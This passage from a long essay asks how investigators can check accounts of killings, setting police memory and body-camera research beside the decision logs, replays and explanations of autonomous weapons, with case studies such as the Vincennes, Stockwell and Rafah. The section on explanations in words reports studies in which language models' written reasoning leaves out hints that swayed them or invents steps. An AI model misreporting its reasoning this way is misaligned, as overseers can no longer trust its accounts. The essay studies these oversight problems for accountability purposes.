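Many police officers now wear body cameras, so their forces have to decide whether an officer who has shot someone may watch the footage before making a statement. Most of the American forces surveyed still allow it. According to the US Department of Justice's *Officer Review of Body-Worn Camera Recordings After an Incident*, the share fell from about 92% to 56% over roughly a decade, though the two figures do not cover the same agencies.

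The Major Cities Chiefs Association (2024), which represents large American police forces, wants officers to watch the video before they report, because memories of events that last a few seconds contain gaps and distortions. The psychologist Kathy Pezdek wants them to report first. In *Principles for Developing a Body-Worn Camera Policy for Police Officers* (2023), she compares the video to DNA evidence. If a fingerprint examiner is told that a suspect's DNA was at the scene before examining the print, the police no longer have two independent pieces of evidence. Likewise, an officer who has seen the video is no longer a separate witness, and Pezdek thinks that a perfect match between the officer's memory and the video should arouse suspicion.

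Experiments support the police chiefs on accuracy. Adams, Paterson and MacDougall (2020), in *Law and (rec)order*, had 97 students watch a theft in virtual reality while wearing simulated chest cameras. A week later, students who saw their own footage wrote statements that were about 98% accurate and contained about 45 correct details. Students who watched a nature documentary instead wrote statements that were 90% accurate and contained 29 correct details. The Department of Justice reviews a study of 362 police recruits in which those who saw their footage made fewer factual errors. A smaller study of 51 officers found no significant difference in errors, though officers who had watched their footage reported more details.

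Adams and colleagues also measured a drawback of watching footage. The students' faces had pointed an average of 38 degrees away from their chests, so they had seen things that their cameras missed. These off-camera details made up 4% of the correct details in statements by students who had watched their footage, compared with 8% for the others. Some students had written a statement before watching and could then edit it. They typically added about ten correct details, but they also deleted more than three times as many true details as false ones. They may have forgotten what the camera missed or stopped trusting their memory of it. Either way, a reader of the final version would not know that they had seen it.

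An officer's beliefs during a shooting are important, but the camera doesn't record them. The Department of Justice describes an experiment in which Pezdek and colleagues put 61 officers through a shooting simulator and questioned them twice, with some watching the video in between. Watching the video made the officers' accounts more accurate, but they also dropped some details they had first reported and added others. Pezdek's team concluded that the video alters officers' memory of their own state of mind as well as of the event. If the video shows a gun on the floor that a dishonest officer never noticed, he could also claim that he fired because of it.

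The usual compromise is for officers to write a report, watch the footage, and then add to the report. Dutch researchers tested this with about 100 officers who arrested an aggressive suspect in a training exercise, and found that the revised reports were more accurate and complete than the originals. According to the Department of Justice, officers who watched first did no better than officers who wrote first. Two of the researchers, Vredeveldt and Kesteloo, advise in *Researchers*, an article for a police website, that officers should keep the first version and mark every change, with the moment in the footage that prompted it. Adams and colleagues' results support keeping the first version, because students who wrote first still left off-camera details out of their final statements, and those details remained only in the original drafts.

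Experts also disagree about when officers should give statements. Artwohl suggested that officers may give better statements after at least 24 hours and some sleep, while Pezdek calls the benefit of waiting for a night's sleep a myth and wants a thorough report within 24 hours. People tend to remember less when they expect a device to remember for them, but there is less support so far for the worry that officers with cameras therefore pay less attention. In *Misplacing Memory*, Blaskovits, Jenkins and colleagues (2021) gave 25 of 50 officers a camera before a simulated lethal encounter and promised them the footage, then pretended that it had failed. Those officers remembered about as much as the others, although a study of this size could only have detected a fairly large effect.

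The gun on the mast avoids part of this problem, because showing it a video can't change its decision log. If it stored its raw sensor data, investigators also have the images its software used, whereas a camera on a sentry's chest records a different scene from the one he saw. But somebody still has to look at those images and decide whether the man was a threat. Whether the software's own explanations can be misleading is a separate question.

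### What viewers see in the same footage

In 2001 a police officer in the US state of Georgia ended a car chase by ramming the fleeing car, leaving its driver, Victor Harris, unable to use his arms or legs. Harris sued. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled against him by eight votes to one, holding that the police video contradicted his account so plainly that no reasonable jury could believe it. The Court put the video online so that people could judge for themselves.

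Dan Kahan, David Hoffman and Donald Braman showed the video to 1,350 Americans for *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (2009). Most agreed with the Court, but Black viewers, poorer viewers, liberals and people with strongly egalitarian values were more likely to think that the chase had not been worth the danger or that the police shared the blame. Kahan and colleagues objected less to the Court's reading of the video than to its claim that no reasonable person could read it differently.

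Information from outside a video also changes how people interpret it. Roche, Fenimore and Taylor (2022), in *But did they get it "right"?*, showed 943 people the same ambiguous video of a police shooting but gave them different information about the man the officers shot. Viewers judged the officers' actions more appropriate if they were told he was holding a weapon. Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017) found that people who identified more with the police remembered more information that matched the officer's report, and that knowing how an encounter ended influenced people's conclusions about it.

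People can also judge honest officers harshly when video contradicts their reports. *Body-Worn Camera Versus Officer Reports* (Anderson, Jones and Strange, 2025) describes two experiments with 1,580 people about an officer who shot a man in the leg and reported seeing a knife. People who learned that the video showed no knife trusted the officer's report much less. In the larger experiment, where participants read about the video but did not see it, they also became more willing to charge the officer and find him guilty. The police chiefs therefore have reason to fear mismatches between reports and video, even though memory research predicts that honest officers will produce them. Participants still thought it more reasonable for officers to write their reports before watching the video.

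Camera position also affects viewers' judgments. UCLA Anderson Review's *Do Body Cams Give Police an Unintended Break?* reports that people judge police less harshly when they watch body-camera video than when they watch dashboard-camera video. Adams and colleagues cite a study in which viewers of the same incident saw the officer's actions as less intentional when they watched body-camera video, which barely shows the officer. A weapon's own camera has the same limitation because it shows the target but not the weapon or the people who might have stopped it.

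In *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent* (2016), Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse ran four experiments with 1,610 people, using security footage of a real murder and replays of violent tackles in American football. People who saw the action in slow motion judged it more intentional than people who saw it at normal speed did, partly because they felt that the person had more time to act. The difference remained even when viewers knew how much time had really passed.

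Investigators of a killing by an autonomous gun may have to decide whether the soldier supervising it had time to switch it off. Because the gun may act faster than anyone can follow, they will probably study the last seconds in slow motion. These findings suggest that a soldier who had one second may then look as if he had plenty of time.

The other risk comes from the decision log. If investigators read "armed intruder, 0.83" before they watch the video, they may see a rifle where they would otherwise have seen a rake, much as Roche and colleagues' viewers judged a shooting differently after hearing about a weapon. This is an inference, because nobody in these experiments saw a label produced by a machine, and people might trust software either more or less than they trust a police report. Even so, investigators should watch the recording and write down what they see before anyone shows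 them how the software classified it. This precaution takes little effort and resembles the write-first rule for officers. Investigators should also watch the recording at normal speed. Caruso and colleagues found in four further experiments that showing people both speeds reduced the effect of slow motion but did not remove it.

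## Technical tests of what a machine's log can explain

Unlike a sentry's memory of a shooting, a stored file does not change unless somebody alters it, but it holds only what the weapon's makers chose to keep. Tracing one decision from the camera to the attack gives an idea of how much evidence that leaves investigators.

### From the camera to the attack

Suppose an army sends a small drone at dusk to patrol a road and attack armed people without further approval. The drone kills a farmer walking home along the road with a hoe over his shoulder.

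The drone's camera takes 30 pictures a second. Each 1,920 by 1,080 colour picture is about 6 megabytes before compression, so a 20-minute flight produces roughly 220 gigabytes. A memory card can hold that, but a drone that explodes on its target destroys the card, and radio links are slow. Over a link of 5 megabits a second, sending the last five seconds of uncompressed video would take about 25 minutes. Makers will therefore tend to compress the video or drop most of it. Heavy compression discards detail that people hardly notice but that can change what the software computes, so a replay on compressed video does not exactly repeat the original decision.

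Before analysing a picture, the software typically shrinks it, perhaps to 640 by 640 pixels. To rerun the decision, investigators most need this smaller version, which the drone could send in about two seconds.

A neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers called weights, then searches the picture for objects. Its makers set the weights by training it on example pictures. For each object, the network produces a position and a score between 0 and 1 for every label it can assign. Software commonly keeps only the top label, so the log might record "armed, 0.81" for the farmer and omit his score of 0.74 for "person with tool".

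Suppose the target rules tell the drone to attack if the "armed" score reaches 0.75 in three of the last five pictures and the person is inside an area that an officer drew on a map. The farmer's last five scores were 0.71, 0.78, 0.69, 0.77 and 0.81, so the fifth picture triggered the attack. If the log keeps only the final score, the identification looks fairly certain. The full series shows that the scores kept crossing the threshold. The software in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 similarly kept changing its label for her.

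Officers may change the thresholds and the map between missions, so the log also needs to show which version was in use and who set it. Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, tested a record of this kind for cloud software. It lists which version of each rule applied, the circumstances, and which options the system rejected and why. This record was enough to answer all six of Chernov's audit questions, while an ordinary log was enough to answer two. Chernov designed the record and chose the questions, so the gap probably overstates the record's advantage, but an ordinary log clearly leaves a lot out.

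Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, estimates that records like these would take up 70 to 175 megabytes an hour for a warehouse robot documenting ten decisions a second, thousands of times less than raw video. Storing the video that investigators would need to check the software's conclusions therefore costs far more than storing the conclusions themselves.

For the last step, the attack, a log can record the time of the command, the drone's position, and whether anyone still had a radio link to call it off. If the farmer noticed the drone and threw down the hoe two seconds before impact, the only pictures of that were probably on the drone when it exploded.

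### Running the decision again

Suppose the army hands over the five pictures and the software, with its weights and settings. The investigators replay the decision, and the fifth picture scores 0.81 again. This shows that the software attacks the farmer when given these pictures, which makes a forged log or a momentary hardware fault less likely. A score of 0.62 would show that something was wrong with the records. For example, the army might have supplied a later version of the software.

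They then edit all five pictures, changing one thing at a time, and run the software again. The numbers below are invented.

| Change | "Armed" score in the fifth picture | Attack? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | Yes |
| Hoe removed | 0.12 | No |
| Rifle in place of the hoe | 0.94 | Yes |
| Hoe held low, at his side | 0.52 | No |
| Same scene in daylight | 0.38 | No |
| Threshold raised to 0.85 | 0.81 | No |

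From this the investigators learn that the hoe mattered because he was carrying it on his shoulder in poor light. A sentry could not tell them anything so precise. They can also ask the people involved better questions, such as whether the makers tested the drone at dusk, who chose 0.75, and whether anyone had suggested 0.85.

The edits can mislead, because a network may react to the blurred patch where the hoe used to be. Investigators can guard against this by restaging the scene with an actor, the same hoe and the same type of camera on the same stretch of road at dusk. Investigators also learn the effects of only the changes they think to make. If the software was reacting to the shape of a tree behind the farmer, they would not find out until they tried removing the tree.

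None of these tests shows how likely the man was to be armed. The network learned to produce the score of 0.81, which need not be the probability that he was. Suppose that 10,000 people use the road and 50 of them are armed. If the drone flags 90% of the armed people and 2% of the others, it flags 45 armed people and 199 unarmed ones. Fewer than one in five of the people it would attack are armed, even though it ignores 98% of unarmed people. To work this out, investigators need the makers' test results and some idea of who uses the road, and neither is in the log.

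### Why a replay can come out differently

Computers round fractions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Different chips and software libraries add in different orders. According to *DiFR* (2025), which deals with language models, a rerun can match the original exactly if investigators use the same model, the same software to run it and the same device. On graphics chips, according to *EigenAI* (2026), differences can come from the chip itself, the mathematical libraries and the program that runs the network.

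Drones are more likely to carry small, low-power computers. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, tested a small image classifier on four Raspberry Pis, which are cheap single-board computers. On one device, changing only the software that does the arithmetic altered the outputs for all 1,000 test images, typically by a few parts in 100,000, but never changed the label. When they converted the network to 8-bit whole numbers, every output was identical on all four devices.

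A difference that small would not matter for the farmer, because his last score was well above 0.75, but it could matter for someone who scored 0.75001. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra also describe earlier work in which researchers crafted images so close to the boundary between two labels that switching processors flipped the label.

In the same experiment, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra asked for one arithmetic component, and the system accepted the request but used another without warning. A settings file is therefore weak evidence of what was running when the drone attacked, and the log should record which component the system actually used.

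*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a way to keep the order of additions constant, which should make different graphics chips produce the same results. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a method for reproducing a graphics chip's arithmetic exactly on an ordinary processor. An inquiry could avoid most of the difficulty by running the replay on a computer identical to the drone's, if the army provides one.

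Timing can cause larger differences than rounding. A drone's computer may skip pictures when it is busy, whereas a laboratory replay can process all of them. If the drone skipped the picture that scored 0.69 and the replay includes it, the rule about three pictures in five may give a different result. The log therefore has to show which pictures the software processed.

### Tracing a decision and understanding it

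Temel's paper presents TRACE, a design for robots that records each decision as a chain from sensor reading to action. In one simulation, a warehouse robot stopped because a worker was 1.5 metres away. The log contained a collision risk of 0.70 and a statement that the robot would have slowed down instead of stopping if the worker had been at least 2 metres away.

TRACE's main result is 98.6% "evidence traceability", the share of the factors behind a decision that the log links to a particular sensor reading. This figure comes from 500 simulated decisions and depends heavily on the record-keeping failure rates Temel chose, such as corrupting 3% of evidence links. Temel estimated the scores of rival methods from their design without running them. Temel acknowledges that no investigator has tried to use the logs.

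The score also does not measure whether a decision was right. A complete TRACE log of the farmer's death would get 100%, because it would link the attack to the "armed" label and the label to a patch of pixels. A second measure, "decision reconstructability", only checks that the log contains the action, the alternatives and a stated reason. Temel reports a score of 98.1% on this measure, but also writes that 23 of the 500 records fell short, which would make it 95.4%.

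Temel considers it an advantage that outside reviewers could compare the log with the safety rules without seeing the network's weights. Withholding the weights would suit manufacturers but seriously hamper investigators, who cannot replay anything without them.

TRACE can lead investigators to the exact pictures in which the network misidentified a hoe as a rifle, but it can't explain why. Researchers have tried to explain such errors with saliency maps, which colour the parts of a picture that supposedly most influenced the network's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a check that Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. The check replaces the network's weights with random numbers, erasing everything it learned, and then redraws the map. If the map barely changes, it was not showing what the network had learned. Two well-known methods, guided backpropagation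 and deconvolution, failed. A map can also pass, because it depends on the weights, and still be useless to the person reading it.

Researchers still find methods that fail the check. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a network that recognises crop diseases, using a correlation in which 1 means that the old and new maps rank the parts of the picture identically. Randomising just the final layer lowered the correlation to 0.39 for one method, Grad-CAM. For another, SmoothGrad, it was still 0.81 after two stages of randomisation, which suggests that much of the map followed the outlines in the photograph. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising three layers hardly changed the maps from one method.

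The result can also depend on how researchers compare the maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a map that was almost unchanged after randomisation by one measure of similarity (0.96 out of 1), but only about 11% of its most highlighted areas stayed the same, roughly what chance would produce.

A saliency map of the farmer might mislead investigators about what the software responded to. It would very likely highlight the hoe, but the hoe is a thin dark line against an evening sky, so a method that merely picks out edges would highlight it whatever the network had learned. Removing the hoe from the image and running the software again would give much better evidence, because it measures the software's own output.

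### Explanations in words

A manufacturer could add a language model that writes a sentence for each attack, such as "The man was carrying a long object at shoulder height, consistent with a rifle." The sentence would read much like a sentry's statement. Many language models already write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have tested whether that text matches how the model reached its answer.

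The usual test is to add something that could influence a model's answer and check whether its written reasoning mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports tests in which researchers added a suggested answer to questions. Models usually chose that answer, often when they would have chosen another without it. The written reasoning mentioned the suggestion only about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both models from early 2025. In another test, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Its text looked like an ordinary calculation, but analysis of its internal computations found that it had worked backwards from 4, choosing an intermediate value that would produce it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes similar results from Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model's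 internals showed that the reasoning was invented but its text did not.

Models also differ in what their written reasoning leaves out. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared three models on tasks that required them to stay faithful to a source document. When GPT-4o departed from the source, it most often discussed the document's structure in its reasoning without mentioning the departure. Claude usually argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation. An investigator could challenge that argument, but would find no explanation of the departure in GPT-4o's typical reasoning.

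*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that models trained to reason are more faithful than others, though far from perfect. Studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, as on a hard problem with several steps. These findings offer little reassurance here, because a network labels a hoe in a single pass, and a sentence that a language model writes afterwards plays no part in the decision. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) also found that written reasoning matched the answer less well when the model was less certain of the answer, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. If that carries over to weapons, the explanations would be worst in borderline cases like the farmer's.

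People also explain their own choices wrongly, as the experiments with the stockings and the swapped photographs showed. I don't think we can tell from the experiments whether people or language models are worse at this, because the tasks are so different.

An investigator can check a machine's explanation more easily than a person's. The stocking researchers needed many shoppers to detect the effect of position, and they could not show what had influenced any one shopper's choice. With a language model, researchers can ask the same question a thousand times with the hint and a thousand times without it. *Position* (2026) describes a test that suits an inquiry well, in which investigators change the factors given as decisive and see whether the decision changes as the explanation implies. If the drone's explanation gives the hoe's height as the reason, investigators can lower the hoe and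 see whether the score changes.

However, unlike a language model's explanation of a drone's decision, a sentry's account of a shooting gives investigators evidence of what someone believed, even if the sentry is wrong about the causes.

### Flight recorders for robots

The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. They had accidents in mind, and their later work mostly concerns robots that help people at home or at work. Brundage, Avin and colleagues, in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), likewise asked standards bodies to write audit-trail requirements for AI in safety-critical uses, so that a regulator could trace the steps that led to a self-driving car's accident.

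A recorder has limited space, so it overwrites its oldest data. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) notes that an aircraft's recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours, whereas a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds. Thirty seconds would cover the drone's attack on the farmer but not the previous hour, in which the drone might have flagged and then dismissed six other people carrying tools. The record of that hour would be the best evidence that someone should have noticed the problem.

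Winfield and colleagues also set out a way to use the data, called why-because analysis. Investigators draw a chart of events and test each link by asking whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. This counterfactual test covers people's actions as well as the machine's. For example, investigators could ask whether the farmer would have died if the officer had drawn the patrol area 200 metres further north. A replay can help answer this, but investigators also need to know why the officer put the line where it was.

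*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) later proposed a draft standard for time-stamped records of a robot's sensors, movements and decisions. The decision field is optional, and when it is used it must hold a code but need not include a reason. The suggested timing is one reading of movement and short-range sensors every two seconds and one camera picture every ten seconds. That may be enough for a slow robot in a care home, but the drone's five pictures would all fall between two recordings, so a weapon would need a far more demanding standard.

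Winfield's group has also tested a recorder in a staged accident, described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024). Volunteers played warehouse workers, one of whom wore a powered frame that strengthens the arms. He got into a scuffle with a colleague, who fell and accused him of pushing on purpose. Later he was lifting a box alone when the frame lost power and the box hit him. Two volunteer investigators, who did not know the script, interviewed everyone and then examined the recorder's data.

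The investigators were confident that the power had failed, because every reading dropped to zero at that moment. They could not determine whether there had been a push. The data showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which favoured the accused man, but the muscle sensors had failed to record that day. Nobody had planned the sensor failure, so it was a fair sample of what happens to recorders in use.

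The investigators also found the data hard to read, and neither was an expert on the machine. Afterwards they thought they should have looked at the data before the interviews to ask better questions, but they warned that logs are persuasive and can mislead because they record only part of what happened. They recommended a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the robot is switched on and working, because otherwise a row of zeros could mean that either the robot or the recorder had failed. This was one staged accident with two investigators, but I know of no better test of whether people can use such a record.

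### Protecting the log from its owner

Each record in Winfield and colleagues' draft standard ends with a checksum, a short code computed from the contents. This reveals accidental damage but not forgery, because a forger can change the record and compute a new checksum.

A hash chain is a stronger safeguard because each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If an officer changes the farmer's score from 0.81 to 0.95 in entry 500, that entry's fingerprint changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 501. To hide the change, the officer would have to rewrite every later entry. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the technique to work by Haber and Stornetta on time-stamping documents, and a related design now protects public logs of website security certificates.

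But an army that controls the whole log can rewrite the whole chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening genetic designs, explains this weakness and also notes that anyone can cut off the end of a chain and leave a shorter one that is still valid. The remedy is for an outside body to hold the latest fingerprint and the number of entries. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that if the operator alone runs the log, everyone still has to trust the operator.

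Even a perfectly protected log can omit events. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for software agents, states that it does not try to ensure that every event reaches the recorder. Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof of why this matters, which can easily be applied to weapons. Suppose an army claims that in May its drones attacked only people who scored at least 0.75. If a drone also attacked a child who scored 0.40 and nobody logged it, the army's log would be the same as if the claim were true. The log alone therefore cannot establish that the claim is true, although a single logged attack on someone who scored 0.40 would prove it false.

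An experiment that Zhao cites had the same result. Researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log that a software agent's control program kept about itself caught none of them, while a log kept outside the program caught all 28. *Hearsay* (2026), which examines the same kind of record, tested whether careful reading could make up for the lack of an outside log. AI models and a panel of people read the records, and the best of them noticed only half of the alterations. In all sixteen agent frameworks that the researchers audited, the control program wrote the only record.

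Numbering the entries helps a little. *HANSARD* (2026) explains that if independent monitors number everything that passes through a channel, a missing entry leaves a visible gap. But this works only on monitored channels.

Investigators of drone attacks therefore need a record that the drone's operators did not write, such as an armoury's count of warheads or the ground station's radio log. If four warheads were missing but only three attacks were logged, the difference would need explaining. But both records normally belong to the operators' own army, and Zhao's reasoning works only if the writer of the first record does not control the writer of the second. In a war, independent evidence is more likely to come from the farmer's injuries, his neighbours' phones and fragments of the drone. These fragments occasionally hold some of the drone's code, as in a case from Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine.

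## Killings by people in which a recording could be checked against the account

Independent recordings already exist for many killings by people. Passers-by film shootings on their phones, cities run traffic cameras, and many police officers wear cameras. When a recording turns up, investigators can check the shooter's account against it. What happens next depends largely on who has the recording.

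### Complaints against the Chicago police

Killings are too rare for most statistics, so the best evidence on whether recordings help investigators comes from ordinary complaints about police conduct. In Chicago, investigators mark a complaint "sustained" if they find enough evidence of misconduct and "not sustained" if they cannot settle it either way. Recordings should help most with complaints that would otherwise be "not sustained", where investigators may have little beyond one person's word against another's.

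Chicago's 22 police districts received body cameras at different times, so Çubukçu, Sahin and colleagues could compare complaints in districts that had cameras with complaints in districts still waiting for them (*Body-Worn Cameras and Adjudication of Citizen Complaints of Police Misconduct*, 2021). After the cameras arrived, investigators closed significantly fewer complaints for lack of evidence, and they upheld significantly more and disciplined the officers. Racial differences in the share of unsettled complaints also faded. The journal version, *The Effect of Body-Worn Cameras on the Adjudication of Citizen Complaints* (2023), covers complaints filed between 2013 and 2020.

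Discipline was very rare to begin with. The researchers' summary for a general audience, *The concrete effects of body cameras on police accountability* (Route Fifty, 2021), reports that 2.1% of the complaints filed between 2010 and 2016 led to discipline, and that the rate was about a third lower when the complainant was African American. Even if cameras had doubled the overall rate, about 24 complaints in 25 would still have ended without discipline.

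Better evidence is the obvious explanation for the change, but cameras may also affect who complains. Suppose a district receives 100 complaints and investigators uphold five. If cameras discourage 40 people whose complaints the footage would have disproved, the share upheld rises from 5% to about 8%, although investigators are no better at finding misconduct. Officers may also behave differently on camera. The comparison between districts cannot fully separate these effects from the value of the footage as evidence.

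In November 2015, in the middle of the period studied, a court made Chicago release a police dashboard video of the death of Laquan McDonald, a 17-year-old whom an officer had shot 16 times. The city had held the video for 13 months. Officers had reported that McDonald threatened them with a knife, but the video showed him walking away. A jury convicted the officer who fired of second-degree murder, and a judge acquitted three others of conspiring to cover up for him. The scandal also led the city to replace its civilian investigating body, which could have changed how complaints ended whether or not officers wore cameras. Because that reform reached every district at once and the cameras did not, comparing districts helps separate the effect of the cameras from that of the reform.

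In *A Randomized Control Trial Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (2019), David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock randomly assigned cameras among 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, and found no detectable effect on the use of force, the number of complaints or court outcomes. Officers without cameras often worked beside colleagues who had them, which may have hidden some of the effect. The larger effect in the Chicago study is compatible with these results, because that study tested whether footage changes what investigators conclude, while the Washington trial mainly tested whether cameras change what officers do.

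The Chicago result is encouraging but applies only partly to killings, because most complaints concern conduct far less serious than a shooting and the officer under investigation rarely faces prison. Chicago also had civilian investigators whose job was to look at the footage. The cases below differ most on that point.

### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the Airbus for an attacking F-14 fighter. Later that day Admiral William Crowe, the most senior officer in the American armed forces, told reporters that the aircraft had been outside the commercial air corridor, descending and flying fast towards the ship.

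That account came from the crew, who had been reading the aircraft's height from their screens. Their ship's combat system, Aegis, which combines radar tracks and guides missiles, had recorded the tracks and the operators' console actions on tape. A Navy inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty played back the data, which showed an airliner inside its corridor, sending a civilian identification code and climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it. When the ship fired, the airliner was at about 12,000 feet and flying at about 380 knots. Data from a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, matched.

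Several sailors nevertheless told the inquiry that the aircraft had been descending. Fogarty thought that one sailor's mistaken report of a military identification code had convinced others that they faced an F-14, and that under stress they had unconsciously distorted the figures to fit that belief. The inquiry called this "scenario fulfillment". The Canadian officers who remembered a gun pointing at them may have made a similar mistake, though the sailors had the correct altitude on a screen in front of them.

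Nancy Roberts and Kristen Dotterway (1995), in *The Vincennes Incident*, offered a different explanation. The *Vincennes* and the *Sides* had at first tracked the airliner under two different numbers. The system kept one number for the airliner and gave the other to a distant American aircraft that really was descending. A sailor who typed in the reassigned number would have read out that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

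If Fogarty was right, the crew failed under pressure and the remedy is training. If Roberts and Dotterway were right, much of the fault lies with whoever designed a system that could reassign a track number in the middle of a fight. The tapes proved that the crew's account was false, but they did not show which sailor looked at which number or how that sailor interpreted it.

If the ship's software had chosen the target by itself, it would have used the altitude on the tape, so investigators would have had no misreading to explain. They would still have had to find out why the software treated an airliner as a target.

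The Navy held the tapes and investigated its own crew. It published the awkward result about the altitude within seven weeks, but it was less open about the position of the *Vincennes*. Crowe did not publicly acknowledge until 1992 that the cruiser had been inside Iranian territorial waters when it fired. The Navy punished nobody, and the captain, Will Rogers, later received a medal for his period in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without accepting legal liability.

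### The man on the train at Stockwell

On 22 July 2005, the day after a group of men tried and failed to bomb London's transport system, surveillance officers followed Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician, from a block of flats police had linked to one of the suspects. Two firearms officers caught up with him on an underground train at Stockwell station and shot him seven times in the head and once in the shoulder. He was unarmed and had nothing to do with the attempted bombings.

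The Metropolitan Police said that day that his clothing and behaviour had added to the officers' suspicions. Early reports described a bulky coat and a man vaulting the ticket barrier. Footage from the station's cameras disproved both details, showing him in a light denim jacket, picking up a free newspaper and going through the barrier with his travel card.

Investigators found no footage of the platform or the carriage, so they depended on the people who were there for accounts of the shooting itself. The firearms officers went back to their base and wrote their accounts together the next day. One of them, known as Charlie 12, said he had shouted "armed police" and that Menezes had stood up and come towards him. Passengers who gave evidence did not remember a warning.

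The jury at the 2008 inquest, asked specific questions about those seconds, found that Charlie 12 had not shouted "armed police" and that Menezes had stood up but had not moved towards him. The coroner had told the jurors that they could not return a verdict of unlawful killing, which left lawful killing or an open verdict. They returned an open verdict.

The conferring made the accounts weaker evidence, though it did not prove that anyone had lied. When two officers write their accounts in the same room and both mention a shout, an investigator cannot tell whether they agreed on a lie or one adopted the other's honest mistake. Police guidance changed around the time of the inquest to say that officers should not normally confer before giving their first accounts.

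The inquest also showed how easily a written record can be changed. A Special Branch officer testified that he had deleted a line from his computer notes before giving evidence. According to the deleted line, Cressida Dick, who commanded the operation, had at first said that the man could be allowed onto the train because he was not carrying anything. The Independent Police Complaints Commission investigated and found no deliberate deception, but the deletion came to light only because the officer himself mentioned it.

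Prosecutors decided in 2006 not to charge any individual. In 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police of breaking health and safety law, and the judge fined it £175,000. Patricia Armani da Silva, a cousin of Menezes, challenged the decision not to charge the officers at the European Court of Human Rights. She argued that English law too readily excused shooters who acted on an honest but unreasonable belief, and that prosecutors had demanded too much evidence before bringing a case. In *Armani da Silva v. the United Kingdom* (2016), the court rejected her complaint by thirteen votes to four, finding no great difference between the English test and its own test of honest belief.

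A camera in the carriage would have settled whether anyone shouted and whether Menezes came forward. If it had shown him sitting still, a jury might have found the officers' fear harder to believe. But the officers said they thought he was a suicide bomber about to kill everyone in the carriage, and they had formed that belief from what colleagues told them before they saw him. Footage of him sitting quietly would have been consistent with that belief, since a bomber can sit quietly too. To test it, investigators needed to know what the surveillance team had said over the radio about his identity and what the commanders had heard, but witnesses disagreed about this.

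An autonomous weapon in the carriage would have had no belief for investigators to examine, but someone would have had to add Jean Charles de Menezes's face, or the address he came from, to its list of targets. The mistake at Stockwell happened at that stage, hours before the shots, so a log that began when the weapon detected a man in a denim jacket would have missed it.

### The ambulances at Rafah

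Before dawn on 23 March 2025, Israeli soldiers killed 15 rescue workers in Rafah, in the southern Gaza Strip. Eight worked for the Palestine Red Crescent, six for Gaza's civil defence service and one for the United Nations. The army said that vehicles had approached its troops suspiciously, without headlights or emergency signals, and that the dead included a Hamas operative and eight other militants. About a week passed before rescue teams could recover most of the bodies, which soldiers had buried in the sand near the crushed vehicles.

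One of the dead, a paramedic named Rifaat Radwan, had been filming on his phone when the shooting began, and the phone was still with his body. In early April *The New York Times* published the video, which showed clearly marked ambulances and a fire engine driving with headlights and flashing emergency lights on, followed by several minutes of gunfire. The army then withdrew its statement about the lights, which it said was based on what the soldiers had told it.

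The army's own inquiry, published on 20 April, found professional failures, breaches of orders and a failure to report the incident fully. The army dismissed the deputy commander of the battalion involved for giving an incomplete and inaccurate report, and reprimanded the brigade commander. The inquiry found no indiscriminate fire and no executions, and said six of the dead were members of Hamas, a claim the Red Crescent rejected. It also accepted that the deputy commander had not recognised the vehicles as ambulances because he could not see well at night.

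That last finding remains in dispute even with a good recording. The video proves that the lights were on, but it was shot from inside the convoy, so it does not show what the vehicles looked like from the soldiers' position. Investigators could help settle this by putting an ambulance with its lights on at the same distance on a similar night. They would still depend on the officer's account of what he thought when he gave the order, and the army dismissed him for an inaccurate report of the same events.

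By the army's own account, observers watching from the air had told the troops that the vehicles were approaching suspiciously. Whatever those observers saw or recorded, the army's false statement about the lights stood for nearly two weeks. Two medics survived and could say what had happened, but the army abandoned its version only after a video from a victim's phone appeared. The phone was in a mass grave and could easily have been broken or never found.

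### Three shootings in Minneapolis

In the winter of 2025–26, the American government had about 3,000 federal immigration officers in Minneapolis and St Paul at the peak of an operation called Metro Surge. Over 17 days in January 2026, officers there shot three people, killing two. Cameras recorded at least part of each encounter, and the cases have proceeded quite differently.

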